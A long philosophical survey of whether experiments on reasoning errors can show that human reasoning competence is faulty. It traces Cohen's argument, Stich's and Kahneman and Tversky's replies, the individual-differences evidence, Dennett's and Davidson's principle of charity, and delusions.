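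Even Stich, Cohen's most persistent critic, thought this part of his work useful. In 1991 Stich agreed that it is not easy to show that someone has reasoned fallaciously. She may have understood the question differently from the experimenter or added premises of her own, and it is often hard to tell how much inattention or poor memory affected her answer. Stich accepted that in any particular case psychologists might be wrong to think that a fallacious rule was part of someone's competence, but he could not see why they *must* be wrong in every case.

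Cohen's conclusion therefore allows that people may reason badly every day, even about matters of life and death, and that most of them may make the same mistake. But it implies that no possible experiment could justify what Samuels and colleagues call the pessimistic interpretation, according to which the errors show that people's underlying competence is defective.

### How the argument differs from a principle of charity

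Writers on the dispute often group Cohen with Dennett and Davidson, who reached similar conclusions. But Cohen based his argument on where norms come from rather than on what interpretation requires, as they did.

Cohen's argument is different from the argument that interpreters must assume people are rational. The argument about interpreters would lose much of its force if a device could read a person's beliefs directly from her brain, because nobody would have to interpret her words or actions. Cohen's argument would be unaffected. If the device showed that a student believes the card with the 4 doesn't matter, Cohen would agree that she believes it and call it a performance error. But if people discovered a source of norms that did not depend on human intuition, Cohen's first premise would be false and his argument would fail. An interpreter would still have to work out what people believe,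 and might still have to assume that they are largely rational to do so.

Dennett's account also has a wider scope than Cohen's, since it applies to anything with beliefs, including animals, machines and Martians. Cohen's argument applies only to those whose intuitions count as evidence for the norms, and he made it about normal human beings. If a Martian's settled intuitions favoured betting on black after five reds, Cohen could say that it had beliefs but that its reasoning competence was bad.

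## Do the replies to Cohen succeed?

Cohen could dismiss a Martian gambler's intuitions, but not a human gambler's. If people's settled intuitions differ, Cohen's method gives no way to decide whose should set the norm. Most replies to him start from this difficulty.

### If people have mastered different rules

Stich used Cohen's comparison with grammar against him. Grammars vary even among English speakers, such as an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter, and Stich saw no reason to expect less variety in people's rules of reasoning. He thought Cohen's suggestion that reasoning competence may be innate was unsupported. Variety is not a problem in linguistics, because nobody asks which grammar is correct. But a theory of norms has to say how people ought to reason, and Cohen's method would produce a different theory for each competence.

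Cohen could accept this and hold that each person's rules are right for that person. Stich replied that nobody judges reasoning this way. If someone draws a stupid inference that accords with the rules she has mastered, those rules are stupid too.

Cohen could instead let the majority decide. Stich doubted that most people share one set of rules, since even the most common set might belong to only a small share of people. He also thought a majority could be wrong, and gave the example of regression to the mean. Students who get the top marks in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. Most people seem to ignore this when they make predictions. Stich concluded that most people predict badly, not that regression is safe to ignore.

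In both cases Stich relied on our unwillingness to call certain inferences good. Cohen could fairly reply that Stich was using Cohen's own method of testing a theory of good reasoning against intuitions about cases.

Cohen's other answer was that rules of inference must converge because there is only one world to know. A gambler who expects black after five reds will find, if he keeps count, that it comes up no more often than usual. But if experience brings people's rules together, then a rule seems to be good because it fits the world, and people's agreement is only a sign that it does. Cohen would then have to give up his premise that intuition is the only source of norms. He might reply that people also have an intuition that failed predictions count against a rule. Probably nearly everyone does. But we would have to study people to learn whether that intuition is strong enough to lead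 everyone to the same rules, so this reply can't support the claim that no possible experiment could reveal a faulty competence.

It is harder to say how much people's rules differ. Stich thought the experiments made substantial differences very plausible, but people can give different answers while sharing a competence. The five students in 128 who solved Wason's puzzle may have applied the common rules better. Stich later drew on research by the psychologist Richard Nisbett, who found that East Asians tend to explain events by their context, while Westerners tend to explain them by the properties of the objects involved (described in Winther's 2013 review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2*). This is good evidence that people think differently, but weaker evidence that they have different norms, because two people can look for causes in different places and still accept the same laws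 of probability.

### The gambler who thinks it over

Stich and Nisbett had already attacked reflective equilibrium in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, a year before Cohen's article appeared. They argued that some plainly invalid rules would count as justified on Goodman's account. Their main example was the gambler's fallacy. Many craps players believe that a seven becomes more likely with every throw of the dice that fails to produce one. Stich and Nisbett thought that many of these players would still accept the rule after it was spelled out and they had thought about it. The players' rule and judgments would then agree, which is all that Goodman required for justification.

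They could even point to a logic textbook. In 1874 Henry Coppée, who held the university chair Goodman later held, wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger".

Cohen's best reply is that Coppée had confused two claims. Before anyone starts throwing, the chance of getting at least one six in 25 throws is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{25} \approx 0.99$$

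After 24 throws without a six, the chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six. Someone who confuses this with the chance of at least one six in 25 throws might abandon the gambler's fallacy once he sees the difference. If he does, he had not yet reached reflective equilibrium.

In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) admitted that only research could show whether a particular bad rule survives enough reflection, but he thought the possibility was enough for his argument. If surviving enough reflection is what makes a rule justified, then any rule that survived would be justified, however absurd, and nobody believes that. This is a strong objection to Goodman, as Stich read him. It is weaker against Cohen, who systematised the intuitions of normal people in general and could treat a few stubborn gamblers as exceptions.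 The objection would threaten Cohen's view if there were a great many such gamblers.

One way to strengthen the test is to require "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules must also fit her other beliefs, such as her views on psychology or the nature of meaning. A gambler who believes that dice have no memory would then have to give up either that belief or any rule that conflicts with it. Stich replied that hardly anyone could say what a given person would accept after such a review. He also pointed out that many people are attached to outlandish philosophical views, and these views might protect a bad rule instead of exposing it.

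Stich and Nisbett preferred to change whose equilibrium counts. On their account, calling an inference bad means saying that it breaks the rules that experts in that kind of reasoning would accept on reflection. This fits how sensible people behave, since someone who finds regression to the mean baffling usually stops trusting his own intuition when he learns that statisticians accept it. It also makes sense of the psychologists' experiments, because we should expect untrained people to fall short of expert standards in statistics, just as they do in physics.

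### Why Stich gave up on experts

Stich still defended this answer in 1985, but by 1988 he had abandoned it. One problem was how to identify the experts. If they are the people who reason well, the account is circular. If they are whoever a group regards as experts, then followers of a charismatic guru reason well when they copy him, as the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman had pointed out. Even a genuine community of experts could endorse an absurd rule under the influence of an ideology.

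These problems might only show that philosophers needed a better account of what "justified" means, but Stich came to think that even a perfect one would not help. Other cultures may judge beliefs by different concepts. He cited research on the Yoruba of West Africa by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, who reported that the Yoruba word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "knowledge", covers only what a person has witnessed. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would not qualify, because it rests on inference and other people's reports. If another culture's reasoning satisfied its own standards as well as ours satisfies ours, knowing this would not help anyone decide which way to reason. In Stich's view, only people who value inherited standards for their own sake should care whether their reasoning meets them.

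This argument also undercuts Stich's earlier case against Cohen, which had relied on what we are willing to call good reasoning. Stich now proposed asking instead what a way of reasoning achieves for the person who uses it. People want to be happy, to predict and control nature, and often simply to have true beliefs, and a way of reasoning can help or hinder each of these goals. He developed the idea in his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*.

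The verdict on the gambler depends on his goal and his stake. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, a bet on either colour loses 1/37 of the stake on average, or about 2.7 cents per euro. A man who switches to black after five reds therefore loses no more on average than if he had stayed with red. If he doubles his stake because he thinks black is due, he loses twice as much on average. If he wants to understand how the wheel works, his belief that black is due misleads him whatever he bets.

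Stich accepted that the verdict depends on what a person values. Winther lists the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Fred Dretske among the critics of this relativism. Another difficulty is closer to Cohen's concerns. To find out whether a rule wins money, someone has to keep records and draw conclusions from them, which requires rules of inference. People can test those rules by their results too, but they cannot test all their rules at once, so they have to trust some because they seem right. Cohen was right that intuition is hard to do without. But if results can overturn any particular rule, finding a rule intuitive does not guarantee that it is sound.

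### Standards that improve

Grammar and reasoning also have different histories. In *Rationality and Charity*, Thagard and Nisbett (1983) pointed out that English grammar has changed over the past 400 years without getting better, whereas methods of inference have clearly improved. Modern logic can be used to assess complex arguments that Aristotle's system could not handle. According to the philosopher Ian Hacking, the modern concept of probability is only about 300 years old. People have to learn the law of large numbers (roughly, that large samples are more reliable than small ones), and they now use it to correct their intuitions.

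Thagard and Nisbett thought the comparison with grammar failed for another reason. Speakers of a language know its grammar almost by definition, because the language is whatever they speak. Nothing similar guarantees that people know how to reason. Nearly everyone can infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", but university students with no training in statistics differ markedly in how well they reason statistically about everyday problems.

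Cohen's answer to the history was that the mathematicians who developed probability theory also started from principles that seemed right to them, and perhaps only worked out what everyone was already committed to. For example, in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Hardly anyone finds this obvious, yet it follows from assumptions that most people accept. On this view, missing it would be ignorance, as with the two hospitals, rather than irrationality.

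This answer depends on how people respond when someone explains a rule to them. If they already accept the principles, a short explanation should usually be enough.

### Failing to apply a rule and failing to grasp it

Kahneman and Tversky answered Cohen in the journal *Cognition* in 1979, and each wrote a commentary on his 1981 article. Kahneman's complained that Cohen's side recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West (2000) quote this remark in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* and think it raises a serious problem, because if a critic can always blame an error on inattention, a misreading or the wrong norm, no result will count against the people in the experiment.

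In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) proposed a way to tell which errors should be excused. They called a mistake an error of application if there is evidence that people know and accept the rule they failed to apply, and an error of comprehension if people do not recognise that the rule is valid.

One of them asked squash players whether the better player is more likely to win a game to 9 points or a game to 15. Most said it made no difference. The longer game favours the better player, because luck matters less over more rallies. If she wins 60 per cent of rallies and every rally scores a point, she will win about 80 per cent of games to 9 and about 86 per cent of games to 15. Nearly all the players accepted this explanation at once and admitted their mistake. They already knew that larger samples are more reliable but had not thought of a game as a sample.

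Cohen would have welcomed this result, since an error of application is very close to what he called a performance error. Other results fit his view less well. Wason and Johnson-Laird tried what they called "therapy" on people who had failed the selection task, showing them the consequences of their choices and pointing out where they had contradicted themselves. This made little difference to their later performance on the same task. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people had failed to comprehend the rule.

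The results for Linda were mixed. Among college students without statistical training, 81 per cent agreed that X is always more probable than X and Y together. Only 6 per cent agreed with a false statement about probability on the same list, so the students were not agreeing with everything. But when Kahneman and Tversky presented an argument applying the same rule to Linda, only 43 per cent of untrained undergraduates said it was correct, compared with 83 per cent of graduate students in psychology. Many untrained students evidently accept the rule in general but reject it in this case. They are not in reflective equilibrium, and the experiment does not show whether they would eventually give up the rule or their judgment about Linda.

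It is also unclear how much help an experimenter may give. Kahneman and Tversky imagined Socrates leading a student through the problem of the two hospitals. He asks whether the student agrees that a day's births are a sample, that large samples deserve more confidence, and that a day with over 60 per cent boys is far from the true proportion. A few questions like these would bring almost anyone to the right answer. Cohen could say that the student had been committed to it all along, but he defined intuitions as *immediate* and *untutored*, and the student's answer would be neither.

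Hints can also create the intuition they are supposed to uncover. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Maya Bar-Hillel gave people a set of problems that differed only in their base rates. People used the base rates even when the rates were irrelevant, presumably because they assumed that anything the experimenters kept changing must matter.

Regression to the mean is the hardest case for Cohen. Suppose that fathers and sons have the same average height and the same spread of heights, and that the correlation between their heights is 0.5. The best prediction for the son of a man 10 cm above average is then 5 cm above average. The best prediction for the father of a son 5 cm above average is 2.5 cm above average, but many people expect the first prediction to work in reverse and so predict 10 cm. Regression also violates people's intuitions that a good method should at least allow every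 prediction to be exactly right and that a systematic effect must have a cause.

A tempting alternative is to predict that each son will be as tall as his father and each father as tall as his son. Kahneman and Tversky noted that both predictions cannot be right on average unless the heights match perfectly. To see why, let $F$ and $S$ be how far a father and his son are above the average height, and let a bar mean the average over all families. If sons of fathers at each height average that same height, then $\overline{FS} = \overline{F^2}$. If fathers of sons at each height do so too, then $\overline{FS} = \overline{S^2}$. It follows that

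$$\overline{(F-S)^2} = \overline{F^2} - 2\,\overline{FS} + \overline{S^2} = 0$$

which is possible only if every son is exactly as tall as his father.

Anyone who systematises people's intuitions about prediction therefore has to discard some strong and widespread ones. Cohen allowed for exceptions, but he had scattered ones in mind. He could reply that people care more about consistency than about these intuitions, so the correct rule is still the one they have mastered. But he would then be attributing to them a rule they find counter-intuitive. Kahneman and Tversky observed that students struggle to understand and apply it even when they are taught it. It is then hard to see what Cohen adds by saying that people have mastered the rule, beyond saying that it is correct.

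Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people reason with different rules for different subjects, not that they lack the right rules altogether. People who fail a problem about vowels and numbers may solve one about letters and stamps, so it would be misleading to say simply that they have or lack the rule. If Kahneman and Tversky are right, people may have no general competence of the kind that Cohen thought must match the norms.

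### Whose intuitions should count?

The philosopher Paul Thagard called Cohen's approach populist, because it relies on the average person, and called Stich and Nisbett's elitist. Stanovich and West point out that the choice is rarely between experts and everyone else, because on nearly every disputed problem some untrained people agree with the experts. It is therefore worth asking who those untrained people are.

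Paul Slovic and Tversky had suggested a test in 1974. If a norm is right for a problem, people should accept it more readily as they understand it better. They applied the test to a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between lotteries. In a standard version there are 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
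| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, but prefer D to C. This violates the independence axiom of decision theory, under which people should ignore any outcome that is the same for both options. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Slovic and Tversky gave people the arguments for and against the axiom. People found the argument against it at least as convincing as the argument for it, and they tended not to change their choices to fit the axiom. A standard norm therefore did poorly in this test, which was partly the work of Tversky, a founder of the heuristics-and-biases programme.

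Stanovich and West looked instead at differences between people who had received no such help. They gave reasoning problems to about 180 students in one study and about 530 in another, and compared the results with scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Students with higher SAT scores did better by the standard norms on every task in the table.

| Task | Correlation with SAT score |
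|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid, whatever one thinks of its conclusion | 0.47 and 0.41 |
| Wason's selection task | 0.39 |
| Assessing arguments without favouring one's own opinion | 0.36 and 0.37 |
| Trusting a large sample over one vivid case | 0.35 and 0.38 |
| Judging from figures whether two things are related | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis without changing several things at once | 0.22 |
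| Not judging a decision by how it turned out | 0.17 |

A task has two figures if both studies used it. A combined score for all the tasks in the larger study had a correlation of 0.55 with SAT scores, which corresponds to about 30 per cent of the variation between students.

Critics of the standard norms had themselves appealed to this kind of evidence. In 1982 Cohen defended people who revise their probability estimates more cautiously than Bayes' rule requires, arguing that their caution was unrelated to measured differences in how well people process information. In 1971 N. E. Wetherick dismissed the selection task because he had seen no evidence that more intelligent people solved it, but Stanovich and West later found that they did.

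They also found that students who did badly on one problem tended to do badly on others, with many correlations between 0.25 and 0.40. Random lapses would not produce this pattern, but lasting limits on memory and attention could, and Cohen sometimes counted those as causes of performance errors. However, some students with modest SAT scores solved each problem, which counts against that explanation because it shows that the problems do not require exceptional ability.

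Training can also change people's answers. Thagard and Nisbett reported that it significantly improved how people used statistics on everyday and scientific problems. In the earlier results on the Linda problem, it seemed to help only when people compared the two statements without any others. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1982 that 50 per cent of psychology graduate students broke the conjunction rule in that version, compared with 86 per cent of untrained undergraduates, though the two groups may have differed in more than their training. The training may have taught the graduate students to accept the rule without teaching them to notice when it applied.

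The ablest people do not always favour the standard norm. Stanovich and West asked students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has just under a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Students who answered above 90 per cent had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10 per cent. The pattern was similar for the taxicab problem, and explaining the Bayesian answer did not move people strongly towards it on either problem.

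Stanovich and West suggest that such a reversal may mean the norm is wrong for the problem. That seems unlikely for the disease problem, because the person was chosen at random and the base rate is plainly relevant. They also suggest that the students who gave low answers may not have been using Bayes' rule at all. Someone who ignored the test and repeated the figure of one in 1,000 would have counted as Bayesian. The same students also made less use of statistical evidence on other problems. If so, the reversal is only weak evidence against Bayes' rule, but it shows that able people's answers are not a safe guide to the norm unless we also know how they reached them.

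## Does the principle of charity make people rational by definition?

To find out how students reached their answers, a psychologist has to say what they believed about the problem and inferred from it. Dennett and Davidson thought this limits how irrational the students could turn out to be, because anyone who attributes beliefs to people assumes they are rational.

### Dennett's chess computer

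Dennett's favourite example is a chess-playing computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, and a programmer could predict it from the code. Most opponents can do neither, so they work out which move would be sensible, given the position and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he called anything whose behaviour it usefully predicts an intentional system. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

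The method requires some idea of what is sensible. Stich quotes Dennett's rough rules in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981). Under these rules, an intentional system believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history. It wants what it ought to want, given its biological needs and the practical ways of meeting them. It does whatever would be rational for something with those beliefs and desires. Taken strictly, the rules describe an ideal reasoner that has no contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from what it believes.

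Dennett made no claim about the internal machinery that produces behaviour. He imagined two robots that both act like a woman called Mary, although one computes its actions by a method quite unlike hers, and he attributed the same beliefs to both. This helped him defend our treating one another as responsible agents, because if attributing beliefs involves no theory of the brain, discoveries about the brain are unlikely to show that people have no beliefs.

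In his 1985 article, Stich drew an argument against the psychologists from this picture:

1. To attribute beliefs to something is to treat it as an intentional system.
2. An intentional system is fully rational.
3. We therefore cannot attribute beliefs to anything that reasons irrationally.
4. To infer is to form new beliefs from old ones.
5. Anything that reasons irrationally therefore has no beliefs and does not infer.

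If this is right, a report that people infer irrationally contradicts itself. Stich pointed out that the argument doesn't prove people rational, because they might turn out to have no beliefs at all. He said only that Dennett had "at least flirted with" the argument.

### The wrong change

Stich's counterexample is a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. Say a glass costs 12 cents, Stich pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back 11 cents instead of 13. Stich's first thought would be that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head. An observer who insists that the boy is fully rational could suppose instead that he thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat Stich out of 2 cents, but Stich would assume neither.

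Dennett wrote that when a prediction based on rationality fails, we look for missing information or unusual goals before we question anyone's rationality. Stich thinks Dennett was wrong about familiar mistakes. When someone fails Wason's puzzle, we don't usually suspect that he misunderstood the instructions or wanted to fail. If an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window, we understand what happened, yet an ideal reasoner could not have forgotten it. Dennett accepted that his kind of explanation puts "prediction of lapses in principle beyond its scope", but the psychologists were studying lapses.

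Insisting that people are rational can also be unkind. Thagard and Nisbett, drawing on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, argued that people who think everyone reasons perfectly are quick to blame disagreements and injuries on self-interest. Such people would be quick to call the boy at the lemonade stand a cheat.

Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that there may be no definite belief to report. Several beliefs would fit the change the boy gave. He may have thought that 25 less 12 is 11, that the glass cost 14 cents, or that the coins in his hand came to 13. Each of these conflicts with other things he knows, and if someone points out the mistake, he will probably apologise and hand over 2 cents. It seems wrong to say that until then he firmly believed that 12 and 11 make 25. On Dennett's view, a rigorous explanation of the lapse would have to describe how the boy's mind or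 brain does subtraction, rather than what he believes.

This is plausible for a single slip but much less so for a mistake that someone makes every time. A boy who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will work out 42 − 17 as 35, and he can explain how he did it. We can state his rule and use it to predict his answers. Wason's students resemble this second boy, since many of them chose the same wrong cards and some defended their choice vigorously. Even for the single slip, Stich needs to claim only that the first boy reasoned badly, and we can know that without knowing which step went wrong.

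### Safe from all evidence

Someone could defend the argument by insisting that whatever the boy did, it was not inferring. No behaviour could then count against the claim that believers are rational, but only because the claim would be true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", which would stay true even if nearly all men were married. If "belief" applies only to ideal reasoners, then whether anyone has beliefs becomes an open question, and the experiments are evidence that nobody does. The boy would still be 2 cents short whatever word we used for what he did, and psychologists could replace "believe" and "infer" with new words for whatever goes on in people's heads and publish all their results again.

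Stich traced the problem to an ambiguity in the word "belief". Dennett wrote that a person who contradicts himself cannot be coherently described in terms of beliefs. This is a tautology if beliefs are the states of an ideal system, but it is false if they are what we ordinarily call beliefs, because we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. The five-step argument needs both meanings, since step 2 is true only of ideal systems, while step 1 has to be about ordinary beliefs for the conclusion to worry a psychologist.

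The ideal of rationality is also unclear. Stich asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory that vortices carry the planets around, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or merely that there is food there. Logic and decision theory don't determine the answers. Dennett sometimes appealed to natural selection to fill the gap, but that is a separate argument with its own problems.

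A truth by definition can still be useful. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) compares attributing beliefs to measurement. Nobody could use a ruler to refute the rule that if A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If the readings broke the rule, we would conclude that the ruler was faulty. But without the rule we couldn't use numbers for length. A rule about rationality might likewise set out what we have to assume to attribute beliefs to anyone. We would learn something about interpretation from it, but not how well people reason. People would also have to come close to satisfying the rule, as wooden rods do with the rule about length, but they don't come close to believing everything that follows from their beliefs.

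Stich's own account doesn't rely on an ideal reasoner. He thinks that when we say a man believes it is raining, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining", and part of the similarity lies in the inferences he would draw. We can therefore easily describe mistakes that we can imagine making ourselves, like the boy's, and struggle only with those we can't. Stich illustrates this with two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation because nobody has yet proved the theorem that connects his data with the danger. Otto has memorised the order to evacuate the building when a red light flashes, sees it flash, and later says that evacuating never occurred to him. Both failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, but only Otto's story makes us look for a hidden motive. An ideal-reasoner standard would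 treat the two failures alike, whereas Stich can explain the difference, because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. However, his account makes belief depend on who is describing it, since an eccentric interpreter can imagine making mistakes that a conventional one cannot.

### Davidson's background of reason

Davidson required much less than perfect rationality. In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985) he describes coming home one warm afternoon to a row of attached houses in Princeton and walking into the house next door by mistake. He found his neighbour's wife in the living room and was slightly surprised when she offered him a drink, which he accepted. He thought someone had moved the furniture, then that much of it was new, before he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own.

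For a while Davidson had explained away every piece of evidence that he was in his neighbour's house. He thought the irrationality lay in how his belief that he was at home fitted with the rest of his thinking, not in the belief itself, however odd it looked. He normally considered other hypotheses when he had to invent strange explanations, and this time he had not. The irrationality would have been clearer if he had judged that the evidence favoured his neighbour's house and still believed he was in his own. Irrationality in this sense is a conflict among a person's own attitudes, or between her attitudes and principles she accepts.

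Such a conflict is possible only if most of the person's attitudes fit together. Ludwig points out that nobody can believe there is a gun in the desk drawer without also believing that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and a great deal else. Similarly, the boy can give the wrong change only if he knows that coins are money, that the lemonade has a price, and that the customer should get the difference back. If he lost these beliefs one at a time, he might end up giving some customers pebbles and others a handful of coins, whatever they had paid. We would then no longer say that he had miscalculated, because we could no longer say that he was giving change. Davidson concluded that it is not an empirical question whether a creature with thoughts is *in general* rational.

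In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995) he showed how deeply such assumptions enter into interpretation. He imagined an interpreter who knows only which of two sentences a stranger would rather have true. Using a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, she can in principle work out from this what the stranger believes, wants and means. Let $D(s)$ be how desirable the stranger finds the truth of a sentence $s$, and $P(s)$ how probable he thinks it. "It will rain or it won't" is true whatever happens, so its desirability is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

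$$D(s \text{ or not-}s) = P(s)\,D(s) + \bigl(1 - P(s)\bigr)\,D(\text{not-}s)$$

Rearranging this gives the probability:

$$P(s) = \frac{D(s \text{ or not-}s) - D(\text{not-}s)}{D(s) - D(\text{not-}s)}$$

Suppose a farmer values rain at 3, no rain at −1, and "rain or no rain" at 0. He must then think the probability of rain is $(0 + 1)/(3 + 1)$, or one in four. Now suppose he values them at 3, 1 and 0, so that he prefers each of rain and no rain to "rain or no rain". The formula gives $(0 - 1)/(3 - 1)$, or minus one half, which is not a probability. An interpreter using this method has therefore failed to find any belief about rain, even a strange one.

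Davidson did not think that anyone interprets people this way. He also admitted that the formal theory assumes perfect logic and leaves no room for irrationality, so an interpreter who applies it to real people has to allow for their inconsistencies.

Davidson's one firm limit was that nobody can believe a plain contradiction while seeing that it is one. A person can still hold two opposite beliefs as long as she doesn't put them together, which Davidson explained by dividing the mind into compartments, each largely coherent. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that even the compartments need not be coherent, because psychologists might discover a component of the mind that is itself highly irrational, as Freud thought the id was. The argument requires only that such a discovery be possible, not that Freud's theory be true. But a follower of Davidson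 could deny that the states of such a component are beliefs, which would again make people rational by definition.

### Which experimental findings fit?

The findings on the selection task fit Davidson's version easily. The students who admitted that a card broke the rule, yet denied that they had needed to see it, failed to connect two of their beliefs.

The Linda problem fits too, although it shows how far real people are from the formal theory. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 8 per cent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a chance of minus 3 per cent that Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. As with the farmer, no set of probabilities matches what the student says. But nobody concludes that the student has no beliefs about Linda. We know that the student understands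 what bank tellers and feminists are, and most untrained students accept the conjunction rule when it is stated in general terms. The student's answer conflicts with a principle she accepts herself, so Davidson can call it irrational. He can say much the same of the people who used base rates correctly until they read an uninformative description of Dick.

Findings about principles that people don't seem to hold are harder for Davidson. He imagines a tenant choosing among three houses. She prefers the large one at $1,000 a month to the medium one at $800, and the medium one to the small one at $600, because each larger house costs only $200 more. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too much extra to pay. Decision theory forbids circular preferences like these. If she objects that this is his standard and not hers, Davidson answers that everyone subscribes to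 the principles of decision theory, whether they know it or not, so she has broken her own rules.

That answer needs evidence. Most of the people in Slovic and Tversky's study did not come to accept the independence axiom after reading the arguments on both sides. Davidson could say that they were still committed to it, but then it is hard to see what could ever show that someone was not. He could instead drop independence from the principles that everyone shares. He allowed for this when he wrote that there is no definite list of basic principles and that he might have drawn the line in the wrong place.

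Without such a list, the claim is only that people with beliefs must be *largely* coherent, and none of the experiments counts against that. Ludwig defends the claim with a comparison from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who said that calling people irrational because they fail some standard is like saying they can't see because their eyesight isn't superhuman. But the comparison also helps the psychologists, since an optician can discover that most people in a town need glasses even though they can see.

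### How much rationality is enough?

Dennett too had a milder position, which Stich calls the soft line and much prefers to the idealised one. An interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality, then makes allowances for the limits of memory and reasoning that she finds in a particular person or species. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* quotes a remark in which Dennett recommends this approach. She can then say that the boy is bad at subtraction.

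Dennett had doubts about turning such allowances into a theory of belief. He compared this to adding a rule to chess that a game counts as legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. But a theory of belief can allow for errors without counting them as correct. If two beginners overlook an illegal move, they are still playing chess, and the move is still illegal. We need one standard for whether people are playing chess at all and a stricter one for whether they are playing it correctly.

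The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a standard of the first sort in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. Someone with beliefs has to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would be useful to her, and has to remove some, but not all, of her inconsistencies. He argued that no finite creature could make every such inference or remove every inconsistency. Suppose a person wanted to check 100 independent beliefs for consistency by listing every combination of true and false. There would be $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, so a person's failure to do this doesn't suggest that her mind is defective.

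Cherniak thought that no particular inferences have to be among the "some". As Ludwig recounts, he imagined people who find all our hard inferences easy and all our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that this is coherent, because these people would need our concepts to make our hard inferences, and we wouldn't say that someone had a concept if she couldn't make the simplest inferences with it. If a boy could calculate compound interest but couldn't see that three coins are more than two, we would wonder whether he was thinking about numbers at all. Ludwig's objection seems right for the simplest inferences, but it doesn't extend to subtraction with borrowing, let alone Bayes' rule.

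Thagard and Nisbett treated the matter as one of scientific method. They distinguished five strengths of the principle of charity:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't favour that interpretation over others from the start.
3. Don't call people irrational unless you have evidence for an account of what they are doing instead of following the norm.
4. Call people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
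5. Never call people irrational.

They applied the scale to translation, inference and choice, and thought the case for charity was stronger for choice. In all three they rejected the two strictest grades, because a researcher who followed them could miss real departures from the norms, and nobody would teach people to reason better. Under the fifth grade, for example, nobody could conclude that the boy needs help with subtraction.

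They argued against strict charity in translation. If a translation of "and" and "not" works well in a great many cases, they said, we shouldn't abandon it as soon as a speaker seems to contradict himself, because he may really have done so. One of their examples is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel meant it, and any milder translation would get him wrong. But he had a theory about why contradictions could be true, so he is a better example of someone who rejects a norm than of someone who fails to follow it.

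Thagard and Nisbett considered the first two grades too weak and accepted the third. To apply it to the boy, a customer would have to find out what he does when he gets a sum wrong, perhaps by watching him count on his fingers and lose his place. A researcher who follows the third grade can be more confident that people reason badly about Linda than that they reason badly about the cards in the selection task. Kahneman and Tversky had good evidence that people judge Linda by resemblance, whereas psychologists have offered several explanations of why the subject matter makes such a difference in the selection task and have not agreed on one.

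### Delusions

Delusions are a harder test of the principle of charity than the lemonade example. Dennett thought that when a person becomes too unpredictable, we stop describing him in terms of beliefs, and he gave our attitude to the insane as an example. Stich agreed that we can't describe the insane this way, but he thought the reason was that we can't imagine being like them.

People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor who looks exactly like their spouse or another relative has replaced that person. A man with the delusion may admit that his story sounds incredible. He often makes no effort to find his real wife and goes on living with the woman he calls an impostor, although some patients have attacked the supposed impostor.

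The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that delusions are beliefs, even though they conflict with the patient's other beliefs, resist evidence, and sometimes have little effect on what he does. If these faults disqualified a state from being a belief, they would also disqualify many racial prejudices, superstitions and flattering opinions of oneself, which we readily call beliefs.

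Other philosophers disagree. Gregory Currie had suggested that a deluded patient imagines something and mistakes his imagining for a belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, in a reply to Bortolotti, argued that believing something means having a range of tendencies to act, feel and reason in certain ways. If a patient has only some of these tendencies, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether he believes that his wife is an impostor. This resembles Dennett's reply about the boy but is more convincing, because the boy's uncertainty disappears as soon as someone corrects his sum, while the patient may say one thing and do another for years.

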